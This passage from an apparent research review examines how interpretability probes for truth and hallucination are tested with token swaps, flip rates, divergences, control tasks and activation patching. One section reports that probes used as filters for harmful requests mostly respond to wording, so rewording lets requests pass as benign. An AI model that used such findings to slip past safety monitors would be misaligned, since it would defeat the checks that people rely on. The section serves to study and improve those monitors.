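| Factual (correct) | 170 | 132 (78%) | 24 (14%) | 64 points |
| Hallucinated (wrong) | 30 | 8 (27%) | 16 (53%) | −27 points |
| All | 200 | 140 (70%) | 40 (20%) | 50 points |

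The excess among the correctly labelled cases is larger than the overall figure. Among the wrongly labelled cases it is negative, because a push towards "hallucinated" preserves labels that a random disturbance might have flipped. Both results are consistent with a probe that responds to false answers, although the negative excess would look like a failure by itself. If most of the excess were instead among the wrongly labelled cases, that would mean the swap was making the probe call false answers true.

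A flip rate does not show which way the answers changed. When Wang and colleagues presented the irrelevant passage as a possible caption, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on MME, a general test of visual skills, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so almost all the changes were from "yes" to "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B changed 2.3% of its answers on POPE, but its "yes" share fell by only 0.6 points, so roughly 1.5% of answers changed from "yes" to "no" and 0.9% from "no" to "yes".

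### Probe error and the choice of layer

Wrong starting labels also limit how high a flip rate can go. If swaps only push scores towards "hallucinated", the 30 mislabelled answers in group one can't flip, and the highest possible rate is 85%. A less accurate probe has a lower maximum flip rate, so differences in probe accuracy can be mistaken for differences in how models respond.

In the hallucination study, the ordinary probes' AUCs across the six base models and four datasets ranged from 0.70, for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, to 0.94, for Llama-3.2-1B on PopQA. An AUC doesn't fix the error rate at a particular threshold, but we can estimate it by assuming that the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 would then mislabel about 35% of true answers, and one with an AUC of 0.94 about 13%,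 which would cap their flip rates at 65% and 87%. The real caps also depend on how many of the training answers were false, because a probe trained mostly on false answers tends to label doubtful ones "hallucinated". Calculating flip rates only among true answers that the probe first labelled "factual" removes the cap.

The direction that the probe learned can still contain errors after the cases are restricted. A probe with thousands of weights and 2,000 training examples will fit some accidental patterns, and a swap can change the score through those patterns too. The McNemar test and the bootstrap described above do not account for this because both treat the probe as fixed. Training several probes on different samples of the data and repeating the swaps with each would show how much the flip rate depends on the choice of training examples.

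Researchers must also choose which layer to test. Luo and colleagues report flip rates for each model's best-performing layer. If "best" means best at detecting hallucinations, as it does elsewhere in their paper, this rule is reasonable, because a changed label means little when the probe barely works. The rule also doesn't directly select for a large excess. However, results from one layer don't show whether neighbouring layers respond similarly, and the best layer may be at a different depth in each model.

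Choosing the layer with the largest excess would bias the result upward. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the true excess is zero in all of them, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 32 results would average about 8 points. Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias would be smaller, though not zero. The researcher should choose the layer on separate data before running the swaps, or report all the layers.

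### Comparing flip rates with other metrics

Yang and colleagues compared the flip rate with measures that use a model's probabilities directly. Two of these are divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a probe that gives "factual" a probability of *p* before the swap and *q* after it, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

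The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

KL has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. JSD is the same in either order and, with logarithms to base 2, lies between 0 and 1.

A flip rate ignores a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, one of Yang and colleagues' examples, because the fall doesn't cross the threshold. The table compares it with an equal fall that does, using natural logarithms for KL and base 2 for JSD.

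| Probability before and after | Label flips? | Change in log-odds | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | −1.21 | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | −0.40 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals the score *t* for a logistic probe. The change that doesn't flip the label is larger than the one that does on all three continuous measures.

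To measure how often each metric would detect a real effect, Yang's team ran simulations in which they set the effect's size. They started from the real log-odds that two Llama models gave for 100 patient descriptions on three yes-or-no medical questions. They added random noise to imitate harmless paraphrases, and the same kind of noise plus an extra random effect to imitate a targeted edit. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. For the smaller model, with moderate noise and the question of whether a patient needed a visit, JSD and KL detected the effect almost every time once it was large enough. The flip rate detected it little more often than the 5% expected by chance. With no effect present, false alarms averaged 4.3%, so the extra sensitivity did not come from looser tests.

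These simulations probably make the flip rate look worse than it would be in token patching. Yang's team calculated flips from answers sampled from the model's probabilities. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.8, two samples will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if nothing has changed. A probe with a fixed threshold would give the same label both times. The simulated effects also pushed different cases in different directions, whereas a subject swap that makes answers false should push mostly one way. Even in token patching, though, the flip rate would miss every shift that doesn't cross the threshold.

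### A real shift with few flips

Yang and colleagues also tested for a bias they expected to find. They took 4,472 professional biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, from the Bias-in-Bios collection. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words and asked again. As a control, they used paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens.

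For the larger model, Qwen3-32B, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did, a difference of about 31 biographies. This difference is statistically significant, but its small size can understate the effect of gender, which is consistent in the log-odds. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%.

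The two results agree once the margins are taken into account. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so few biographies scored close enough to zero for a shift of 0.5 to flip them. If the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 17.5, about 1.1% would lie within 0.5 of zero on the side that could flip, which is the same order of magnitude as the observed excess.

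JSD was insensitive here because the model is already almost certain at a log-odds of 15, so a shift of 0.5 changes the probability by less than one in a million. The average JSD exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.005, and unlike the log-odds, it didn't show the direction of the shift. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend divergences for detecting an effect and regression for measuring its direction and size. Their regression codes a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, then estimates the average change in log-odds per step. In token patching, every valid swap should shift the score in the same direction, so the mean score shift measures direction and size without any coding.

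With less data, the effect was not significant in the flip rate but was still clear in the log-odds. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller Qwen3-8B had an excess flip rate of 0.3 points (*p* = 0.09), while its log-odds shifted by −0.55 (*p* far below 10⁻²⁰).

### What high, low and equal rates support

A high flip rate after the exact swap and a low one after a well-matched control support the claim that the probe's label depends on the swapped content. The support is strongest if most flips go from "factual" to "hallucinated" and the mean score shifts in the same direction. If both rates are high, the labels are easy to change, perhaps because many scores started near the threshold. In that case, we can learn little about the subject from the exact swap's flip rate alone.

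A low flip rate on the exact swap can mean that the hidden state doesn't respond to the new subject, or that it responds without moving the score across the threshold. The score shifts distinguish these possibilities. A low rate is good evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the subject, but only if the scores barely move and the positive control flips as it should.

If the exact and control swaps flip labels at equal rates, the flips provide no evidence of a specific effect. To claim that there is no meaningful effect, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction. Suppose the limit is 5 points, both swaps flip 20% of labels, and 20% of cases flip under exactly one of them. With 200 cases,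 the 95% interval extends 6.2 points either side of zero, which is too wide to establish equivalence. About 310 cases would narrow it enough.

Flip rates alone, whether equal or unequal, don't show whether two groups respond equally. A group with wide margins could respond much more strongly than another and still flip no more often. This matters most for claims about mechanisms, such as Luo and colleagues' two pathways, because those claims are about how the hidden states respond, not where the threshold is.

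### When a yes-or-no measure is right

Sometimes the label matters more than the score. If a company blocks every answer that a probe labels "hallucinated", its users will notice when a change to the question gets an answer blocked, but not when a score moves from 3 to 2. The flip rate then measures the practical effect directly, provided the test uses the company's threshold.

Felicio gives similar examples for language models. Some systems, such as those that reuse stored outputs or check a new software version against an old one, need a compressed model to make exactly the same choices as the original. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. If both always choose their most probable token, the larger model accepts a draft token exactly when it would have chosen the same one, so the number of changed choices determines how much time the method saves.

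A flip rate may also be the only measure available. JSD, KL and log-odds all require probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and a human judge may answer only true or false. Token patching with a probe rarely has this problem. The probe calculates a score before it assigns a label, so a researcher can save both without extra computation, then use the flip rate to measure how often the label changes and the scores to measure how much the probe's output shifts.

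## When a probe follows wording instead of meaning

A researcher who swaps "South Carolina" for "North Dakota" observes the hidden state only through a probe. If the probe's label flips, the probe may have learned to detect false answers, or something else that the swap changed. If the label stays the same, the hidden state may still encode that the answer is false, but in a direction the probe doesn't read. In two earlier experiments that replaced part of a text and checked a probe's response, the probes often responded to something other than what they were meant to detect.

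### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Some researchers have proposed probes as filters for harmful requests because they need little compute. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last layer's hidden state at the last token. (This is not the Wang team that added irrelevant text to questions about images.) The harmful requests came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the ordinary ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same collections.

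The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content of the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned what makes a request harmful should label the altered requests benign. Across three models and eight pairs of collections, the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the share labeled benign rose to between 83% and 100%.

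These accuracies are close to flip rates because the probe labeled nearly all the original requests "malicious". For Gemma-3-4b-it on AdvBench, the probe classified 99.0% of the originals correctly and labeled 24.4% of the altered versions benign. If the probe had already labeled 1% of the originals benign, between 23.4% and 25.4% of the labels flipped, depending on whether that 1% kept its label. The range is approximate because the 99.0% accuracy may also cover ordinary requests.

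This interpretation assumes that "benign" was the correct label for an altered request, but the paper is inconsistent about that. In one sentence, it predicts that a probe that understood harm would do worse on the altered requests, which makes sense only if "malicious" was still the correct label. In that case, 24.4% would be a good result. A table caption adds to the confusion by calling accuracy on the altered requests high. But the paper describes the high scores after rewording as correct recognition of harmless content, so "benign" must have been the correct label there, and almost certainly in the first test too.

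The appendix includes the prompts for GPT-4o but doesn't mention any human check that the altered requests were harmless. The prompt calls for replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one of its examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some altered requests may therefore be nonsense, and others may still be harmful. Rewording could also have turned nonsense into ordinary English, so some of the recovery may be due to more fluent wording.

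The altered requests probably also included near copies of the probe's training examples. The results for the altered HarmBench requests are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with testing 200 requests. The held-out fifth would contain only 40 requests, so its results would be multiples of 2.5%, but the reported results include 24.5% and 36.5%. A probe trained to label "How to make a bomb" malicious might give a near copy the same label because it memorized that one example. A token-patching study can avoid this by drawing its context samples only from data the probe was not trained on.

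### The missing control

Wang's team changed the content first and the wording second, which gives three of the four possible combinations. The table shows how often the Gemma probe called AdvBench requests malicious.

| Content | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Harmless | 75.6% | 17.3% |

Removing the harm lowered the figure by 23 points, and rewording the harmless requests lowered it by another 58, so the probe responded to both changes but more to the wording. The empty cell matters because rewording might have the same effect on requests that are still harmful. If the probe also classified most of those as benign, it would be detecting the style of AdvBench and little else. If it still classified them as malicious, it would be detecting harmful content, even though the original style was enough to trigger a false alarm.

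Another experiment in the same study suggests that the first outcome is more likely. The researchers trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests, all of which were harmful. They seem to label text "benign" by default when it is unlike the harmful training examples, so the 83% to 100% benign rate after rewording is weak evidence that they recognized harmless content.

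Other results give more direct evidence that wording is enough to sort the requests. A classifier that counts only words and short phrases sorted the original requests with 84% to 100% accuracy. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

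When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether each original request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This is plausible, but they asked only about the original requests, most of which can be classified from word counts alone. Asking about the altered requests would have been a better test.

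Token patching could include both missing checks. After each swap, the researcher would ask the model whether the old answer is correct. If the model answers that Columbia is not the capital of North Dakota but the probe's label hasn't changed, the probe has probably missed information in the model. The researcher would also reword both questions whose answers remain true and questions whose answers have become false, to fill all four cells of the table.

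### Premises that should not matter

Wang's team changed the text the probe was classifying. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) changed the sentences before that text. One prompt contains a question about whether the main function of a tree's trunk is to provide air or support, and ends with the hypothesis, a statement that answering "support" is correct. The researchers could place a relevant premise before the hypothesis, such as "A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree", and mark it as correct.

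Let $p(h)$ be the probability the probe gives the hypothesis without any premise, and $p(h;q^+)$ its probability after the relevant premise. The premise effect is the difference:

$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$$

The researchers also replaced the premise with random letters, written $\tilde q$, or with an unrelated sentence, $q'$. Neither should affect the hypothesis, so any movement is an error. They measured it in multiples of the premise effect:

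$$E_1 = \left|\frac{p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)}{PE}\right|, \qquad E_2 = \left|\frac{p(h;q') - p(h)}{PE}\right|$$

Suppose the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, and the random letters lower it from 0.50 to 0.35. Then $E_1$ is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the irrelevant text moved the probe as much as the relevant premise did.

The table gives the average scores on EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Contrast-consistent reflection (CCR) needs no truth labels and looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation mirror each other.

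| Llama 2 model and probe | No premises in training: scrambled | Unrelated | Premises in training: scrambled | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, logistic regression | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 7B, mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 7B, CCR | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 13B, logistic regression | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 13B, mass-mean | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 13B, CCR | 1.67 | 1.38 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

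When the training text had no premises, random letters often moved a probe at least as much as real evidence did. This was true of the 7B logistic-regression probe, which had 93% accuracy. Training on text with premises roughly halved most of the errors, but they were still large. The bigger model did worse than the smaller one when the training text had no premises, and about the same when it did.

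The scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each score is divided by how far a relevant premise moves the probe, so when that movement is tiny, even a small error looks huge. The researchers trimmed extreme values from their main results, but some of this inflation probably remains. Some "unrelated" premises also have a bearing on the question. For the tree question, they include "Bark is a protective covering around the trunk of / branches of a tree" and "Role means function", which might reasonably influence a judgement. Random letters have no such bearing, but they look so unlike ordinary text that they may disturb the hidden states.

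### Premises marked incorrect

The researchers also marked the relevant premise as "incorrect", written $q^-$. There are two defensible ways to respond. A model that trusts the text should stop treating the premise as support. A model that relies on its own knowledge should ignore the marking, since a trunk supports a tree whatever the prompt claims. Each expectation has its own error score:

$$E_3 = \max\left(\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\,0\right), \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

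In the earlier example, suppose the probability is 0.60 when the premise is marked "incorrect". Then $E_3$ is 0.33 and $E_4$ is 0.67. The two always add up to at least 1, because no response can satisfy both expectations.

On the science questions, the 7B probes whose training included premises scored 0.04 to 0.08 on $E_3$ and 1.16 to 1.27 on $E_4$. They followed the marking, as if the model treated the text as reliable. On SNLI, a dataset of statements about pictures, the pattern reversed, with $E_3$ at 0.76 to 0.80 and $E_4$ at 0.28 to 0.38. The logistic-regression probe gave supported statements an average probability of 0.90 when the picture's description was marked "correct" and 0.81 when it was marked "incorrect".

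The model's own knowledge can't easily explain the SNLI result, because the model has no access to the picture and so no independent evidence that the description is true. The probe more likely responds to the overlap between the description and the statement, and largely fails to register the word "incorrect". If the evidence were never negated in testing, such a probe's scores could look like a sensible response to it.

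Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's hidden state along the probe's direction in the 13B model, and the probabilities of later hypotheses shifted as predicted, by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the direction carries some information from one sentence to the next, even though irrelevant text also affects the hidden state's position along it. Testing whether the model relies on the direction to write its answers requires activation patching.

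Token patching could use the same kind of ratio. The researcher would divide the average size of the score shift after an irrelevant edit by the average size after the subject swap. Averaging first avoids dividing by a very small shift in any single case.

### Context and negation in newer models

In a later paper, *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They defined a truth vector as the difference between the hidden states from which a model begins a true and a false completion, then measured how added context changed its direction and length. Relevant context generally changed the vector more than random or irrelevant context did, mainly in direction for the larger models and in length for the smaller ones. This is more encouraging than the Llama 2 results, but Schouten's team measured how far a sentence moves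 along a fixed direction, not how far the direction itself turns.

Token patching keeps the probe fixed, which is a problem if the direction it reads changes with context. In all four models, the vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never matched. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a more extreme change, in which information that the hidden states represented as factual at the start of a conversation could appear non-factual by the end. Information unrelated to the conversation was generally stable. Replacing one name is a much smaller change, but a fixed probe could still misread its effect.

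*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends using the same fixed direction in every condition and reporting its results beside those of probes retrained for each condition. In a token-patching study, the researcher would collect altered texts with true and false answers, train a second probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the second probe separates true from false answers and the original does not, the hidden states still contain the information and the original probe missed it. If both fail, the hidden states may no longer encode the difference linearly. Retraining does not always help. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes after each rewording, and performance still fell across all ten models they tested.

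Other probes have worked well in new settings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. Probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) generalized from simple facts to facts joined by "and" or "or". Such tests require no new training, so researchers using token patching could check their probe on the altered format before counting any flips.

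Negation is a harder test for probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers got both kinds right.

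A probe would produce the early-layer pattern if it called a statement true whenever the city and the country belong together. This rule is right for every plain statement and wrong for every negated one. It would also do very well in an ordinary token-patching test. "South Carolina" and "Columbia" belong together while "North Dakota" and "Columbia" do not, so the label would flip from "factual" to "hallucinated" as expected, even if the probe did not track truth at all.

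Adding "not" to the answer would distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks only whether the names belong together. "It is not Columbia" is false for South Carolina and true for North Dakota, so the same subject swap should now push the truth probe's score towards "factual", while the other probe's score would still move towards "hallucinated". The probe can read the state at "Columbia" in both versions, because "not" comes before that word. The researcher should first confirm that the probe works on negated answers, since its training data may contain few of them.

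### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing individual words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

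| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The extra layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so it mostly added the ability to memorize. The linear probe also memorized a good deal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

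*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task is a lookup table, so the task may be trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the probes read a randomly initialized model, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes that read the same states.

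To adapt the idea to token patching, the researcher should assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the subject. Truth labels belong to whole question–answer pairs, but these seldom repeat, so a probe trained on a random label for each pair would learn nothing it could apply to new pairs. Instead, every question about South Carolina might get the label "hallucinated" and every question about North Dakota the label "factual", whatever the answer. The researcher would train a control probe on these labels with the same settings as the real one, then apply the same swaps to both.

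If the control probe memorizes the labels perfectly and the two labels are equally common, replacing a subject with another one at random will flip about half of its predictions. A probe can therefore reach a flip rate near 50% without any information about truth. But the control probe's flips would go both ways about equally, whereas a truth probe that starts from true answers should flip almost entirely towards "hallucinated". If the control probe can't learn its labels at all, memorized subjects probably don't explain the real probe's flips.

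This check needs a dataset with several questions about each subject. A real probe may have learned that the model is usually wrong about obscure subjects, and the check misses this shortcut because random labels remove that tendency.

### Randomly initialized networks

Besides randomizing the labels, as a control task does, researchers can check a probe by keeping the labels and randomizing the model's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods, including probes, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions that seemed to respond.

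In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model gave results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave distinguishable results. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews.

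The same thing could happen in token patching. Attention in a random network still mixes earlier words into later positions, so "South Carolina" leaves a trace in the state at "Columbia", and a subject swap changes that trace. A researcher can test for this as follows:

1. Make *B* copies of the model with random weights.
2. Run the original questions and answers through each copy, keeping the true and false marks from the trained model.
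3. Train a new probe on each copy, apply the subject and control swaps, and calculate the excess flip rate.
4. Count the copies whose excess is at least as large as the trained model's.

If *k* copies reach that level, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

With 20 copies, *p* is 0.048 if none reaches it and 0.095 if one does. Also reporting the average score shift would guard against differences in margin between the trained and random networks.

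It also matters which weights the researcher randomizes. If the researcher keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the layers above them, the test measures what those layers add. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places. If a probe does no better on the trained model than on the random copies, the model may still contain the information in its word vectors.

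Passing this test is only a first step, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses. A trained model could beat every random copy because it has learned which cities and states belong together, and the probe might be detecting that association instead of truth.

### What a swap can expose

These problems are also a reason to use token patching. The harmfulness probes were right more than 98% of the time on new requests from familiar collections, and more tests of the same kind would have kept giving similar results. Replacing the content while keeping the wording revealed the weakness. Similarly, the near-perfect scores at layer 4 gave no sign that the probes would rank negated statements backwards.

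Swapping the subject can also reveal when a hallucination probe flags obscure names regardless of the question. Luo and colleagues interpret unchanged labels as evidence about how the model encodes truth, but they could equally mean that the probe ignores the question when it judges some answers.

A label that flips after a swap is harder to interpret, because the probe could be responding to truth, to familiar pairs of names, or to how surprising the answer is. Each additional swap can rule out one of these explanations. Negation, for example, can rule out familiar pairs because it changes whether the statement is true while keeping the names the same.

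## Patching activations to find where a cue acts

Replacing "South Carolina" with "North Dakota" can change every later hidden state, so a flipped label at "Columbia" doesn't show which layers and positions carried the effect. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the hidden state at "Columbia." Activation patching can help answer both questions.

### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda divide the Eiffel Tower experiment into three runs:

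1. Clean run: process "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the internal values of interest, such as the hidden states or the MLP outputs.
2. Corrupted run: process "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Patched run: process "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one value with the one saved from the clean run and let the computation continue.

"Corrupted" means only that this prompt differs from the clean one. To measure the effect, the researcher uses logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patch restores this share of the clean behaviour:

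$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 points, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that scores can fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the wrong way.

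Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris", because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of their experiments, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so a harmful component could lower it by 0.03 at most. Measuring probability missed one of two attention heads that earlier research had found to be harmful, while measuring the logit difference detected both.

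Repeating the patched run for every layer and position produces a map of where patches have an effect. A state that brings back "Paris" isn't necessarily where the model looked up the city, because it may only carry a result from earlier layers.

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean state it replaces. If two states each carry the landmark's identity, restoring either one may bring back "Paris", but corrupting only one may not change the answer, because the other still carries that information.

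### Patchscopes and function vectors

When Luo and colleagues introduce token patching, they cite earlier work on Patchscopes and on function vectors. Both move activations between runs, whereas token patching replaces words.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take a hidden state from a source prompt and insert it into a different target prompt, which they design so that the model will put the state's content into words. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at position *i* and layer $\ell$ of the source, the operation is

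$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state it overwrites in the target. The function *f* can leave the state unchanged or convert it for use in another model. With the target prompt "The capital of X is", for example, a researcher can overwrite the state at "X" with the state of a country's name from some other sentence. If the model continues with the right capital, it was able to get the capital from that one state.

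However, the state may have held only the country's identity, and the layers after the patch may have supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the state.

They also used the method to follow how a model builds the meaning of a name. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", states from the earliest layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, and states from slightly later layers produced descriptions of the Great Depression. Only states from later layers still produced descriptions of Alexander. Similarly, the early states at "Carolina" might not yet distinguish South Carolina from North Carolina.

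Function vectors, from work by Todd and colleagues, summarize a task instead of a single text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) illustrates the patching step with antonyms. The clean prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and the corrupted one, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", has examples that no longer show a rule. For each attention head, the researchers average its output over clean prompts and insert the average into the corrupted run. If $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability of the expected answer *y* ("Dirty") after the corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, and $\bar{a}$ is the head's average output, the head's effect is

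$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Adding together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives the function vector.

Unlike these two methods, token patching can't identify a particular layer or head, because the model computes every state itself.

### Noise or similar words

In 2023, researchers commonly altered the input for the corrupted run in one of two ways. They either added random numbers, called Gaussian noise, to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens or used symmetric token replacement, as in the Colosseum prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with replacement. When they varied the number of layers per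 patch, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

Another experiment suggests that noise damages the mechanism under study and isn't simply the more sensitive method. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name they attend to. On unaltered sentences like this, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads switched to John and otherwise behaved as before. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

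The researchers then restored the outputs of the earlier heads that steer these copying heads. This recovered the whole normalized logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda infer that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, so that its parts stop working together as usual. They call the evidence tentative, and they tested only models with at most 6 billion parameters. Noise didn't always give the stronger peaks, since replacement's were stronger on some arithmetic tasks. They advise using replacement whenever a similar word of the same length exists.

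This is a further reason to match patch samples in token patching. Replacing "South Carolina" with "North Dakota" produces another question that could plausibly have appeared in the model's training data, and the two texts can serve as the clean and corrupted prompts. Similar names also narrow what a patch can detect. Components that respond the same way to all questions about state capitals have nearly the same values in both runs, so patching them does little, and the remaining effects depend on which state the question names. A swap to "Finale" would also reveal components that distinguish states from films.

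Most later studies use real words, but noise is still in use. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses token replacement and averaged activations to avoid the shift that noise causes, while *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) adds noise at three times the usual spread of the starting vectors, as the earlier work did. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) refines the method by keeping only pairs of texts with equal token counts, then patching the positions where the words differ separately from the positions where they match. States at matching words can differ between runs only because of information from the changed words, so patches there can trace where that information has gone.

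### Information the model encodes but may not use

A probe and a patch can lead to opposite conclusions about the same position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might end the second line with "night". Ma and Rui changed "fright" to "fear", saved the hidden states, and copied one into the run with "fright". They counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

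They tested two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In the largest model of each of three families, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but patching that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. There, up to 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%), with the peak at layer 33 of 62. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed near zero in every layer. When the researchers patched all layers at the line break together, the rate was 67% for Gemma, 1% for Qwen and 2% for Llama.

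In Qwen3-32B, a probe can read the rhyme from the model's state at the line break. Changing "fright" to "fear" should therefore change the probe's prediction, so a word-swap test would probably have given a positive result there. But patching the new state in at the line break barely changed the rhyme the model wrote.

Qwen may still use the state despite that near-zero rate, because the word "fright" was still in the text and the model could read the old rhyme directly from it. The line break might carry a second copy of the rhyme information that the model would use if the first were missing. Ma and Rui raise the opposite concern about Gemma, where the state may affect the rhyme only when someone inserts it. The results also come from only five word pairs, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them.

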